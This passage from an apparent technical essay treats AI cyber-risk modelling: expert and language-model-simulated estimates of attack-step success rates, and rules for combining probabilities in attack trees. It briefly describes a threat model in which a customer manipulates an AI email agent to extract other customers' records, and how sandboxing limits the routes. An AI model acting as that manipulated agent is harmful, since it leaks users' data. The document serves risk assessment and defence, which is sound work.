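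The researchers had divided the experts into two groups, and that second range was wide largely because the groups disagreed. One group argued that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that could solve hard technical puzzles would help them a lot. The other saw the puzzles as isolated problems, unlike the messy work of building something that works in a real network. For the fourth task, the first group's final estimates were 55–60% and the second group's were 33%. More runs of the benchmark could not have settled this, because the experts disagreed about what the benchmark measures.

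For the main study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine took part. They worked on the ransomware model, with five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty for each of its ten factors. For each pairing of factor and task, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers in a session led by experienced forecasters and gave a second round of estimates. This one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, according to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*.

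The researchers then turned each expert's answers into a probability distribution. They used the beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, for success rates, and the related PERT distribution for quantities such as the number of attackers. Distributions are needed because people tend to give the most likely value as their best guess, and multiplying most likely values can give a result that is much too low. Suppose an expert's best guess is 0.1 for each of three steps, but larger values are plausible enough that the average is 0.167. The best guesses multiply to 0.001, while the averages multiply to about 0.005 if the uncertainties are independent.

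The researchers combined the experts' estimates by repeatedly picking an expert at random and drawing a value for every factor from that expert's distributions. This keeps each expert's optimistic or pessimistic estimates together.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about success rates, and their disagreement about quantities grew with task difficulty. They also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. The correlation between how far an expert's estimates were from everyone else's and how wide a range the expert gave averaged 0.38, and it varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same estimate for all five tasks.

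Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They had human estimates for only one of their nine models, no objective data linking a benchmark score to an attacker's success, and only one benchmark for each factor. Anterola and colleagues are more optimistic about cyber than about biological risks, because breach reports and test ranges can correct a wrong estimate. That seems right for the overall number of attacks, but leaf values depend on the success rates of individual steps, and data on those are sparse.

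The experts' estimates also don't match the running example, because they are for human criminals with AI help, who can fill gaps in what the model can do. These estimates shouldn't go into the same tree as the success rates of a model working alone.

A reader of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* objected in the comments that if experts agree on narrow questions but disagree about the total risk, they must disagree about the structure of the model, and averaging their narrow answers hides this disagreement. The SaferAI team defended narrow questions but hopes to ask about the total risk as well and use one set of answers to check the other. The same check would help with attack trees.

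### Language models in place of experts

Human experts are too expensive for thousands of estimates, so Murray and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. On the ransomware model, its success rates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower than the human ones, and it sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task, even though the question assumes that the model can do the easier ones too. The leaves of an attack tree are success rates, so they use the estimates that best matched the human ones.

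In February 2026, Lorenz and Fritz repeated both SaferAI studies with panels of simulated experts. In the pilot, the two human groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. A GPT-5.1 panel differed by 5 points from the human group with the higher estimates, and a Claude Opus 4.1 panel by 12.8 points. Because the human groups disagreed with each other, close agreement with one of them is limited evidence of accuracy.

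Lorenz and Fritz also tested the panels on published scores of AI agents on three cyber benchmarks. The GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 panels predicted a missing score from the other agents' scores with an average error of 4.5 to 6.1 points. But the true score fell within the simulated experts' plausible ranges only 39 to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The estimates may be usable as leaf values, but the ranges are too narrow to treat as 95% intervals. Changing the underlying model moved the estimates more than changing the simulated expert's background did, so comparing several models gives a better idea of the uncertainty than varying the backgrounds.

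The ransomware study found that people and models easily confuse conditional and unconditional figures. Its briefing said that 30% of victims pay, and that the payment is $550,000 when they do. When asked about the size of the payment, four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the average over all victims, 30% of $550,000, instead of the full $550,000. When the researchers stated the condition explicitly, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6% of the human median. The same mistake on a leaf would count the failure of an earlier step twice.

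In a pilot survey for *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, recent work from the research organisation GovAI, cybersecurity experts and forecasters judged the effect of a capability directly, without going through a benchmark. When they considered a future in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled attackers build the most dangerous kind of exploit, their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. This condition is easier to interpret than "solves Cybench tasks up to difficulty D", but someone still has to test whether a model meets it. GovAI warns that the sample was small and the estimates highly uncertain.

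It is still unclear whether any of these panels, human or simulated, can be trusted. At the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants doubted that established methods of questioning experts would suit such a technical and novel subject. Some were also uneasy about replacing the experts with language models, since this has had little validation, but there was strong interest in testing the idea because few people understand both AI and the risk in question. Where an evaluator can test a step directly, even ten runs, reported with an interval wide enough to reflect the small sample, are easier to check than a panel's opinion.

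## Combining alternatives: the best option, or the chance that any works

So far, the Entry node in the running example has taken the larger of its children's values, which is 0.6 for phishing rather than 0.3 for a software exploit. This rule is right for an attacker who picks the better way in and tries nothing else. A different rule applies if the attacker can try both, or gets only one try and may pick the worse one.

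*Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012) makes a similar point about attack trees in general. The question "What are the costs?" has no definite answer until it specifies whose costs and whether to take the lowest, highest or average. That wording determines the operation at the OR nodes. For success rates, the maximum answers "How likely is the best attack to work?" but not "How likely is the attacker to get in somehow?"

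### Three rules for an OR node

Let p and q be the success rates of two alternatives. The maximum is simply the larger of the two, 0.6 for Entry.

If the attacker can try both, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works has the same form as for repeated attempts:

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q),

which for Entry is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72. Murray and colleagues use this rule for their OR label, in the equivalent form p + q − pq.

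Under their CHOICE label, the attacker gets only one try. The node's value then depends on how often the attacker picks each alternative. If w is the share of attacks in which the attacker picks the one with success rate p, the value is

wp + (1 − w)q.

An attacker who always picks phishing gets in 60% of the time, which is the probability the maximum rule gives. An attacker who picks at random gets in 45% of the time, and one who always picks the exploit gets in 30%.

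| Rule | What the attacker does | Entry | Root value (product at the AND node) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Tries only the better option | 0.6 | 0.216 |
| Any works, independent | Can try both | 0.72 | 0.259 |
| CHOICE, equal odds | Tries one, picked at random | 0.45 | 0.162 |

The weight w is hard to estimate, but there is some evidence on how human attackers choose. In *How hard can it be?*, Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2024) used MITRE ATT&CK to calculate how often attackers used each technique relative to other techniques for the same tactic. They treat these frequencies as probabilities in attack trees, but note that ATT&CK does not record how often a technique succeeds. The frequencies would therefore work better as weights for a CHOICE node than as values for its leaves. For an AI model, an evaluator can count how often the model tries each way in first when it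 runs a whole attack.

The gap between the rules can be much larger than in the running example. Kordy and colleagues work through an attack on a server with three routes: misusing an insider's access, stealing the machine, or attacking from outside past a firewall. They give every basic action, including the firewall's defence, a success rate of 0.4. The routes succeed with probability 0.16, 0.4 and 0.24, so the chance that at least one works is about 0.62, compared with a maximum of 0.4.

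Where in the tree the analyst applies the rule can also change the result, but not with the maximum. Working up from Entry and comparing the two complete attacks both give 0.216, because multiplication distributes over the maximum. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues require this property for their node-by-node method.

The rule for independent alternatives gives different root values depending on where it is applied. Applied at Entry, it gives 0.259. Applied to the two complete attacks, with probabilities 0.216 and 0.108, it gives 0.301. The higher figure is the chance of success for an attacker who runs both attacks from start to finish, with independent outcomes at every later step. The lower figure is for an attacker who tries both ways into the same network and then attempts the later steps once.

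Fault-tree analysts have long calculated the chance that a system fails for any reason by adding up the probabilities of every combination of outcomes that leads to failure. For Entry, only phishing works 42% of the time, only the exploit works 12% of the time, and both work 18% of the time, which again adds up to 72%. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025) fits both this calculation and the most-likely-attack metric into one mathematical framework. Neither is more correct, since they measure different properties of the same tree.

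### Whether a second attempt is worth it

An attacker who could try every route may choose not to, because each attempt has a cost. If every attempted step succeeds, a second route to the same node only adds cost. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) points out that when steps can fail, extra attempts raise both the chance of reaching the node and the cost. For an AI model, the cost is mostly tokens, time and the risk of being noticed.

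Suppose an evaluator measured phishing and the exploit with 100 million tokens each. The figure of 0.72 then assumes that the attacker has 200 million tokens. An attacker with 100 million could give each method only half. If that lowered the success rates to 0.5 for phishing and 0.2 for the exploit, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, the same as using all the tokens on phishing.

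A second attempt can lower the attacker's overall chance of success by making detection more likely. If the attacker launches phishing and the exploit at once and the extra activity lowers the value for avoiding detection from 0.5 to 0.4, the root value is 0.72 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4 ≈ 0.207, slightly below the 0.216 for phishing alone. The attacker would do better to try the exploit only if phishing fails, provided that the failure hasn't already alerted the defenders.

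### Bounds that hold whatever the dependence

The rule for independent alternatives needs an assumption that an analyst can rarely defend. Without any assumption about dependence, the chance that at least one of two alternatives works still has to lie between two limits:

max(p, q) ≤ P(at least one works) ≤ min(1, p + q).

The lower limit holds because at least one alternative works whenever the better one does. The upper limit holds because P(at least one works) = p + q − P(both work), which is at most p + q, and no probability can exceed 1. The probability equals p + q when the alternatives never work on the same occasion. For Entry, the limits are 0.6 and 0.9. With more than two alternatives, the lower limit is the largest individual probability, and the upper limit is the smaller of 1 and the sum of the probabilities.

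So for an attacker who can try every option, the maximum is the lowest possible chance of success. Nicoletti and colleagues describe it as a safe upper bound, which is correct for their attacker, who knows the tree and tries only the attack most likely to succeed, because no other single attack has a better chance. But a developer who used the same figure to show that a persistent attacker is unlikely to succeed would be relying on a lower bound.

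The maximum is exact under perfect positive dependence. According to *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024), two events have this relationship when at least one of them never happens without the other. For Entry, this would mean that the exploit never works on a network where phishing fails, so the attacker gets in 60% of the time whether or not they also try the exploit.

For cases in between, Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, describe dependence with a correlation coefficient ρ. Their rule for AND leads to the following rule for OR:

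P(at least one works) = p + q − pq − ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

With the values for Entry, this is about 0.72 − 0.22ρ. The correlation can't take every value from −1 to 1, because the success rates limit how often the alternatives can succeed or fail together. Here it must be between about −0.80 and 0.53, and at those extremes the formula gives the limits of 0.9 and 0.6. Outside that range the formula can give impossible results, such as a negative probability for the AND version in one of their examples, so they replace the result with the nearest limit. Their method also accepts a range of correlations. If an analyst can say only that the correlation is between 0 and 0.3, the value for Entry is between 0.65 and 0.72.

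Sometimes even a range is hard to justify. For uncertain inputs in that situation, *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) treats the joint probabilities as unknown and looks for the lowest and highest results consistent with the individual inputs.

When leaf probabilities come from small tests, their uncertainty can easily matter more than the dependence between them. If 0.6 and 0.3 came from ten runs each, the exact 95% intervals would be 0.26 to 0.88 and 0.07 to 0.65. The limits for Entry would then widen from 0.6–0.9 to 0.26–1.

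The choice of rule matters most when there are many alternatives of similar quality. For ten alternatives that each work 10% of the time, the maximum is 0.1, while the rule for independent alternatives gives 0.65. The independent rule is therefore sensitive to how the analyst draws the tree. If the analyst splits phishing into two leaves that differ only in message wording, each with a success rate of 0.6, the rule gives 0.84 for phishing. A third variant would raise it to 0.94, although the attacker can do nothing new.

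Such padding doesn't raise the maximum, but neither does a real addition such as the stolen password that works 40% of the time. Under the independent rule, that password raises Entry from 0.72 to 0.83. If the password would often work where the other routes fail, it does make the attacker more dangerous.

### Easy and hard targets

Differences between targets make alternatives positively dependent, as they do successive steps. For example, an attacker might have two ways into the same mix of networks as before, half easy and half hard. Each works 90% of the time on an easy network and 30% on a hard one, so each averages 60%. On any particular network, the two succeed or fail independently.

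On an easy network, the chance that at least one alternative works is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. On a hard one, it is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. The average over the two networks is 0.75. Taking the maximum of the alternatives' average success rates gives 0.6, which is too low, and applying the independent rule to those averages gives 0.84, which is too high.

The independent rule goes wrong because the first attempt fails mostly on hard networks, where the second is also less likely to work. The second attempt works on only 37.5% of the networks where the first fails, not 60%, because seven in eight of those networks are hard. The chance that at least one attempt works is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.75. An evaluator can measure the 37.5% rate directly by testing the second way in only on networks where the first has failed.

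If results are available for each kind of network, it's even simpler to apply the rule to each kind separately and then average, as in the calculation above.

The maximum is closer to the true chance when targets differ more in how easy they are to break into. If half the networks were easy and each way in always worked on those but 20% of the time on the hard ones, each would still average 0.6, but the chance that at least one works would fall to 0.68. If both always worked on the same 60% of networks and never on the rest, that chance would be 0.6, equal to the maximum.

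Dependence can also raise the chance that at least one alternative works, when each suits a different kind of target. Suppose half of the networks have careless staff and well-maintained software, where phishing works 90% of the time and the exploit works 30% of the time. On the other half, the rates are reversed. Both methods still average 60%, but an attacker who can try both gets in 93% of the time, compared with the 84% that the independent rule gives.

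An attacker with only one try can do nearly as well by first finding out which kind of network the target is. Choosing the right method each time gives a success rate of 90%. The maximum of the averages is only 60%, because it is the success rate for an attacker who uses the same method against every target. It is therefore too low here for a model that is good at reconnaissance, even with a single try.

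### Ratings instead of probabilities

Many risk assessments don't have success rates and use ratings such as low, moderate and high instead. The framework in *MATRA*, by Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, uses such ratings for attacks on systems built from AI agents. The analyst breaks a harmful outcome into objectives that the attacker must all achieve, and lists the routes to each one. Each route is rated on the attacker's skill and on how likely the route is to succeed against the existing defences. An objective's rating is the highest among its routes, and the whole attack's rating is the lowest among its objectives.

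In one example of the method, a developer runs an online booking service and uses an AI agent to help with customer email. The attacker is a customer who wants other customers' records, and has to manipulate the agent and then get the data out. Both objectives rate High. The harm is also High, so the overall risk is Very High, with a score of 9.

The developer then puts the agent's commands in a sandbox without network access, which blocks one of the routes for getting data out. The risk score stays at 9 because at least one route outside the sandbox still rates High, so the maximum doesn't change. The risk falls to Moderate, with a score of 3, only after further controls bring every remaining route down to Low, even though the attacker can manipulate the agent as easily as before.

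The unchanged score is correct for an attacker who will simply switch to another route, and it is a useful warning against judging security by the number of defences. The rule's weakness is that it gives the same rating whether one route remains or ten. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that it may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact. They partly compensate by also reporting the exposure across all feasible routes, and leave a formal method of combining uncertain paths to future work.

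The rule for independent alternatives can't replace the maximum here because it needs probabilities, and the ratings are on an ordinal scale, where only the order has meaning. A Moderate route is more likely to work than a Low one and less likely than a High one, but it has no specific probability attached. If Moderate did mean a 40% chance of success, for example, five independent Moderate routes would give the attacker a 92% chance of getting through.

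Numbering the ratings Low, Moderate and High as 1, 2 and 3 doesn't justify multiplying them, because 1, 2 and 10 would preserve the order just as well. Suppose one pair of ratings is Low and High, and another is Moderate and Moderate. With 1, 2 and 3, the products are 3 and 4, so the second pair scores higher. With 1, 2 and 10, the products are 10 and 4, so the first pair scores higher, even though the attacks are the same. Under either numbering, the minimum is Low for the first pair and Moderate for the second, and the maximum is High for the first and Moderate for the second.

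There are few alternatives to these two rules. If two ratings are on the same scale and it has no fixed end points, there are only four ways to combine them that don't depend on the labels: take the larger, take the smaller, always use the first, or always use the second (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009, *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*).

Even the maximum requires both ratings to be on the same scale. Marichal and Mesiar show that if each rating has its own scale, the maximum and minimum are no longer meaningful, and the only option left is to use one rating and ignore the other. For example, if one team rates phishing and another rates software exploits, the larger of their ratings is meaningful only if High means the same to both teams.

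The final scores in *MATRA* effectively reintroduce multiplication, since they run from 1 to 9 and match the products of likelihood and impact when each is numbered from 1 to 3. A moderately likely attack with moderate impact scores 4 and a highly likely attack with low impact scores 3, but numbering High as 10 instead of 3 would reverse that order. The framework presents the scores in a lookup table and rates both of these risks Moderate, so this does little harm as long as nobody reads a 9 as three times the risk of a 3. An analyst who has measured success rates can avoid the problem by combining them as probabilities and converting only the root value to a rating.

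## Combining required steps: the product or the minimum

The right rule at an OR node depends on what the attacker does, but at an AND node every child has to succeed, so the right rule depends on what the leaf values measure. With Entry at 0.6, the running example has four required steps, with values of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5. The attack works about one time in five if we take their product (0.216) and one time in two if we take their minimum (0.5).

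### Where the product comes from

The product follows from the definition of a conditional success rate. The chance that two steps both succeed is the chance that the first succeeds, multiplied by the chance that the second succeeds when the first has:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

Applying the rule again for each further step gives the earlier equation for a three-step attack. This is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact however strongly the steps affect one another.

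Suppose the four values in the running example are conditional rates, and a model launches 1,000 attacks that begin with phishing. It gets in 600 times. It gains higher privileges in 80% of those attacks, which leaves 480, and moves between machines in 90% of those 480, which leaves 432. Half of these stay undetected to the end, so 216 attacks succeed. The minimum rate, 50%, would give 500 successes, although only 432 attacks got through the first three steps.

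Anterola and colleagues build their attack chains this way. They define each phase's value as its chance of success given that all earlier phases succeeded, and they point out that the formula doesn't need the Markov assumption that only the previous phase matters. They also list ignoring correlation between stages as a simplification, although a true conditional rate would already reflect it. The correlation is lost when the values come from somewhere other than the attack itself, and theirs are provisional values chosen for illustration, in one case borrowed from SaferAI's ransomware model.

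A conditional rate also implies an order of steps, which a plain AND node doesn't record. According to *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (2015), Qin and Lee held that the children of an AND node always have an implicit order and depend on one another, while most of the literature seems to expect the analyst to state any order explicitly. The chain rule works in any order, but the conditional rates depend on the order chosen, so an analyst who uses them should write it down.

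Conditional rates may also depend on which alternative the attacker used. A software exploit might give the attacker administrator rights immediately, so the next step always succeeds, compared with 80% of the time after phishing. If the exploit worked half the time, that route would succeed with probability 0.5 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, slightly more than the 0.216 for phishing, even though phishing is more likely to succeed at Entry. Taking the maximum at Entry would discard the better attack, so with conditional rates it is safer to compare complete attacks.

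### Bounds for separately tested skills

When the rates come from separate tests, the product is right only if the steps are independent, which *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* calls the standard assumption. The paper makes other assumptions to simplify the mathematics, including that the attacker attempts all the steps at once and gets one try at each. These assumptions don't describe an AI model working through a network well.

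Without any assumption about dependence, the chance that n required steps all work still has to lie between two limits:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all steps work) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

To see why, suppose the four steps of the running example would work on 60, 80, 90 and 50 of 100 target networks. The whole attack can't work on more networks than its weakest step does, so it works on at most 50. The lower limit comes from counting failures. The steps fail on 40, 20, 10 and 50 networks, which makes 120 failures in all. If these overlap as little as possible, they cover all 100 networks, and the attack never works.

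The minimum is therefore the upper bound for an AND node, just as the maximum was the lower bound for an OR node. The minimum is exact under perfect positive dependence. In the example, the model would then succeed at every other step on all 50 networks where it stays hidden.

The limits of 0 and 0.5 are too far apart to be very useful. Limits are close together when every step except the weakest nearly always succeeds, or when one step almost never does. For example, if four steps each succeed 98% of the time, the probability that all four succeed is between 0.92 and 0.98, however the steps depend on each other.

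If dependence is positive, so that success at earlier steps never lowers the chance of later ones, the true rate lies between the product and the minimum. For the running example, that range is 0.216 to 0.5. The product can also be too high. In the earlier example, the weak point of each network is either its staff or its software. Phishing works 90% of the time and the exploit 30% on the first kind of network, and these rates are reversed on the second. An attack that needs both steps succeeds 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of the time on either kind, while the product of the two average rates is 36%.

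The minimum can also fail as an upper bound if an earlier step changes the conditions for a later one. Suppose a model maps a network successfully 90% of the time. It moves between machines only 30% of the time when that step is tested separately, but 80% of the time when it has a map. It then completes both steps in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of attacks, above the minimum of 30%. The bound holds only when each separately measured rate matches the rate in the attack, so an evaluator should test each step with whatever the earlier steps would have produced.

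### Easy and hard targets

Both rules can be far off, as the half-easy, half-hard mix of networks from the discussion of alternatives shows. Each step works 90% of the time on an easy network and 30% on a hard one, for an average of 60%. An attack that requires three such steps succeeds on 0.9³ = 72.9% of the easy networks and 0.3³ = 2.7% of the hard ones, or 37.8% overall. The product of the averages is 0.6³ = 21.6% (the match with the running example's root value is a coincidence), and the minimum is 60%.

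The product is too low because each success makes it more likely that the network is easy. Easy networks make up half of the networks the model attacks, three quarters of those where the first step works, and 90% of those where the first two work. The success rate therefore rises from 0.6 at the first step to 0.75 at the second and 0.84 at the third. Multiplying these conditional rates gives the true figure of 0.378.

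With three steps, the true rate is about 1.75 times the product, and the minimum is about 1.6 times the true rate. The errors grow as the attack gets longer:

| Required steps | True rate | Product of averages | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.378 | 0.216 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.174 | 0.006 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 0.061 | 0.00004 | 0.6 |

At ten steps, the product is about 29 times too low, while the minimum is about 3.4 times too high. At twenty steps, the product is more than 1,600 times too low and the minimum is ten times too high. A tiny root value from a long chain of separately tested skills is therefore weak evidence that the attack is nearly impossible.

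An evaluator with results for each kind of network can avoid both errors by multiplying the steps' success probabilities within each kind and then averaging the products, as in the 37.8% calculation. This is exact if the steps are independent within each kind. Even a rough division into weak and well-defended targets is likely to remove much of the error.

### Long chains and finely split steps

Every added step with a value below 1 lowers the product, so the result can depend on how finely the analyst splits the attack.

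As the earlier division of higher privileges into five smaller steps showed, splitting does no harm if the parts have their true conditional rates. The trouble starts when the analyst replaces one test of several steps with a separate test of each. The three-step attack on the mixed networks shows what happens:

| How the evaluator tests the three steps | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| All three in one run | 0.378 | 0.378 |
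| The first two in one run, the third separately | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Each separately | 0.216 | 0.6 |

The product and the minimum both give the true rate when there is only one leaf. Each further split loses some information about how the steps depend on each other, and the two rules move away from the true rate in opposite directions. A wide gap between them is therefore a reason to test some of the steps together, particularly those likely to depend on the same feature of the target.

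Long products are also very sensitive to small errors in the same direction, and few evaluations of a single skill are accurate to within one percentage point. On The Last Ones, the 32-step range, Mythos Preview first completed 3 of 10 attempts. If every step had the same conditional success rate, that rate would have to be 96.3% to give a completion rate of 0.3. If the separate tests were slightly easier than the range, so that each measured rate was one point too high, the product would be 0.42. If each rate was one point too low, the product would be 0.21.

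The minimum doesn't depend on the number of steps. An attack with four steps at 0.5 and one with forty steps at 0.5 both get 0.5. This protects the estimate from arbitrary splitting of steps, but it also makes an attack that really is longer look no harder.

In practice, the minimum tends to fall as the list of steps grows, because small tests are noisy and the lowest of many noisy results is usually too low. If a model's true success rate is 60% at each of four steps, and the evaluator runs each step ten times, the lowest of the four observed rates averages about 0.44. With ten steps, it averages about 0.36. A minimum based on small samples may therefore not be a safe upper bound. An analyst who needs a safer bound could take the upper end of each step's confidence interval and use the smallest of those.

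### A skill needed in two places

An attack may require the same skill more than once. For example, a model has to avoid detection while getting into a network and again while moving between machines, so an analyst might enter the detection-avoidance leaf twice. This halves the product, from 0.216 to 0.108, while the minimum stays at 0.5.

Whether to include the second 0.5 depends on what it measures. If it is the chance of staying unnoticed throughout the attack, including it twice counts the same failure twice. If it is the chance of staying unnoticed while getting in, the later phase needs its own value, the chance of staying unnoticed there given that nobody noticed the intruder getting in. If half of the networks have no monitoring and the other half always catch the intruder, that chance is 1, and the root value is still 0.216. If detection in one phase is independent of detection in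 the other, that chance is 0.5, and 0.108 is correct. Real networks probably fall between these two cases. The minimum is 0.5 in every case, even when the second phase adds an obstacle.

Attack-tree researchers have long disagreed over how to count a repeated step. In an example from *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics*, an intruder must pass a turnstile and then a locked door. A forged badge costs $100 and can get the intruder through either one. Distracting the guard at the turnstile costs $30, and following an employee through the door costs $80. Choosing the cheapest option at each obstacle gives a total of $30 + $80 = $110, which is correct if each obstacle needs a new badge. If the intruder can use one badge twice, the correct total is $100. The diagram alone doesn't show which case applies.

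Counting a shared step twice can also make the wrong attack look best. Kordy and Wideł (2018), in *On quantitative analysis of attack–defense trees with repeated labels*, describe a thief who wants to take money from a bank account. The cheapest attack costs 140 and uses one phishing campaign to get both the username and the password. The usual calculation counts the campaign's cost twice, so a different attack, at a cash machine, looks cheapest at 165.

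Bossuat and Kordy (2017), in *Evil Twins*, argue that the right way to treat a repeated step depends on the question. In their example, an intruder picks the lock of a building and then the lock of an office inside it. An analyst who wants to know which skills the attack requires can count lock-picking once, assuming that someone with the skill can use it at any time. An analyst who wants to list the actual ways of attacking has to count it twice. Horne, Mauw and Tiu, in *Semantics for Specialising Attack Trees based on Linear Logic*, add that repeats also matter because some resources, such as cash and one-time access codes, can be spent only once.

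The same distinction applies to AI models. To judge whether a model has every skill that an attack needs, an evaluator can enter each skill once. To estimate how often the attack would work, they also need to know how often a skill works the second time it is used, which a single sub-capability score doesn't measure. A model that has already succeeded once on this network probably has a better chance of succeeding again than its score suggests.

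### When working up from the leaves gives the right answer

Mauw and Oostdijk (2005), in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, worked out when passing values up node by node gives the same answer as listing every complete attack and combining their values. Both operations must be associative and commutative, meaning that the grouping and order of the children make no difference. The operation at AND nodes must also distribute over the one at OR nodes:

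x AND (y OR z) = (x AND y) OR (x AND z),

where AND and OR stand for whatever operations the analyst has chosen. The product distributes over the maximum, as the discussion of alternatives showed, and so does the minimum. For avoiding detection and the two ways in, min(0.5, max(0.6, 0.3)) and max(min(0.5, 0.6), min(0.5, 0.3)) both equal 0.5.

Some plausible rules fail these conditions. If the rule averages the required steps, the result depends on how they are grouped. The four values in the running example average 0.7, but if the analyst first puts higher privileges and movement under a node of their own, the result is 0.65, although the attack is the same. Mauw and Oostdijk give another example, the cost of defending against every attack. Their rule adds costs at OR nodes and takes the minimum at AND nodes. Suppose there are two possible attacks, one using steps a and b and the other using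 a and c, and blocking a, b and c costs 5, 3 and 4 respectively. Working node by node gives min(5, 3 + 4) = 5, because blocking a stops both attacks. Listing the two attacks and blocking each one as cheaply as possible gives 3 + 4 = 7.

The rule for independent alternatives also fails the distributive condition, so it gave different root values when applied at Entry and when applied to complete attacks. Applying it node by node can still give the chance that at least one attack works, but Kordy and colleagues warn that this is valid only if the tree contains no dependent actions.

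Mauw and Oostdijk allowed a step to have several parents, but counted it as a separate action each time. They remark at the end of the paper that counting each step once would also require that combining a value with itself leave it unchanged. The minimum meets this requirement, since min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5, but the product doesn't, since 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

A shared step can make the node-by-node product too low even if no attack performs the step twice. Suppose a stolen administrator password, which the attacker obtains 55% of the time, provides both entry and higher privileges. The analyst adds it as an alternative at both nodes, but phishing is more likely to work for entry (0.6) and the usual method is more likely to work for higher privileges (0.8), so the root value stays at 0.216. An attack that uses the password for both steps then needs only movement and avoiding detection, so it succeeds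 with probability 0.55 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.2475. Comparing options one node at a time misses this attack, which is the best one, because the comparison doesn't account for one password covering both steps.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that the node-by-node method is safe with shared steps if the two operations meet two further conditions. The first is Mauw and Oostdijk's extra requirement, applied to both operations. The second, called absorption, is that an attack with superfluous steps never changes the answer:

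x OR (x AND y) = x.

The maximum and minimum together meet both conditions. In the password example, they give a root value of 0.5 whether the analyst works node by node or compares complete attacks. The maximum and product together meet only the second condition.

For the product on a tree with shared steps, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues use a binary decision diagram, which represents the tree as a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the attack uses each leaf. The value at each question is

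max(value if no, leaf value × value if yes).

In the example, the first question could be whether the attack uses the password. If it does, only movement and avoiding detection remain, and the value is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. If it doesn't, the original tree remains, with a value of 0.216. The root value is the larger of the two, 0.2475, and the method counts the password only once.

The diagram can become very large. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show that finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared steps is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large tree. In practice, the diagrams are often small, and an analyst with a dozen leaves can list the minimal attacks and multiply the values in each.

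Analysts should therefore say how they counted shared steps. Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues distinguish three approaches in the literature in the extended version of *ATM*. The node-by-node method counts a step once for every parent. A second approach collects the possible attacks while moving up the tree and counts each step once, but it may include attacks with unnecessary steps. The third, which they adopt, considers only minimal attacks.

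None of these methods deals with dependence between different steps. A tree with no shared leaves can still give a badly wrong product if its leaves all become easier on the same weak networks. An analyst who has measured that dependence can convert the tree into a Bayesian network, and *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* describes a procedure for this. But multiplying the probabilities of a node's parents in that network can bring the problem back. *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2020) notes that this calculation is exact only if the graph has no loops. Otherwise the result is an approximation, and an exact calculation has to use the joint probabilities.

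### Choosing a rule

The choice between the product and the minimum follows mostly from how the evaluator obtained the leaf values:

| Leaf values | Rule at AND nodes | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional success rates, in the order of the attack | Product, over complete attacks if the rates differ by route | The chance that the attack succeeds |
| Success rates of skills tested separately | Product and minimum, reported together | A range for the chance of success, if dependence is positive |
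| Separate success rates for each kind of network | Product for each kind, then the average | The chance of success, if steps are independent on each kind |
| One success rate for several steps tested together | None, because the group is a single leaf | The chance of completing that part of the attack |
| Success rates, with a leaf that several nodes share | Product over complete attacks | The chance that the best attack succeeds, if steps are independent |
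| Ratings on one common scale, such as Low to High | Minimum | The rating of the weakest required step |
| Possible or impossible | Either | Whether any attack is possible |

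## How far a strong skill can make up for a weak one

An AI model is rarely equally good at every step of an attack. It may write convincing phishing messages but set off alarms once it is inside the network. How much such a weakness lowers the root value depends on how far the composition rule allows substitution, meaning that a high value at one step makes up for a low value at another. The product allows limited substitution, and the minimum allows none.

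### Compensatory and non-compensatory rules

Statisticians face the same problem when they combine several measures into one index, for example to rank countries. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) calls a rule compensatory if a surplus in one dimension can offset a deficit in another. The arithmetic mean is fully compensatory, because a one-point gain on any measure cancels a one-point loss on any other. Caperna (2023), in *Aggregation methods*, a set of training slides from the European Commission, compares three options scored on safety and taste. The first scores 9 and 2, the second 1 and 10, and the third 5 and 5. The arithmetic mean ties the first two at 5.5, ahead of the third, although the second is probably dangerous with a safety score of 1. The geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product, ranks the balanced third option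 first.

Four imaginary AI models show the same effect on an attack with four required steps:

| Entry, higher privileges, movement, avoiding detection | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Product | Minimum |
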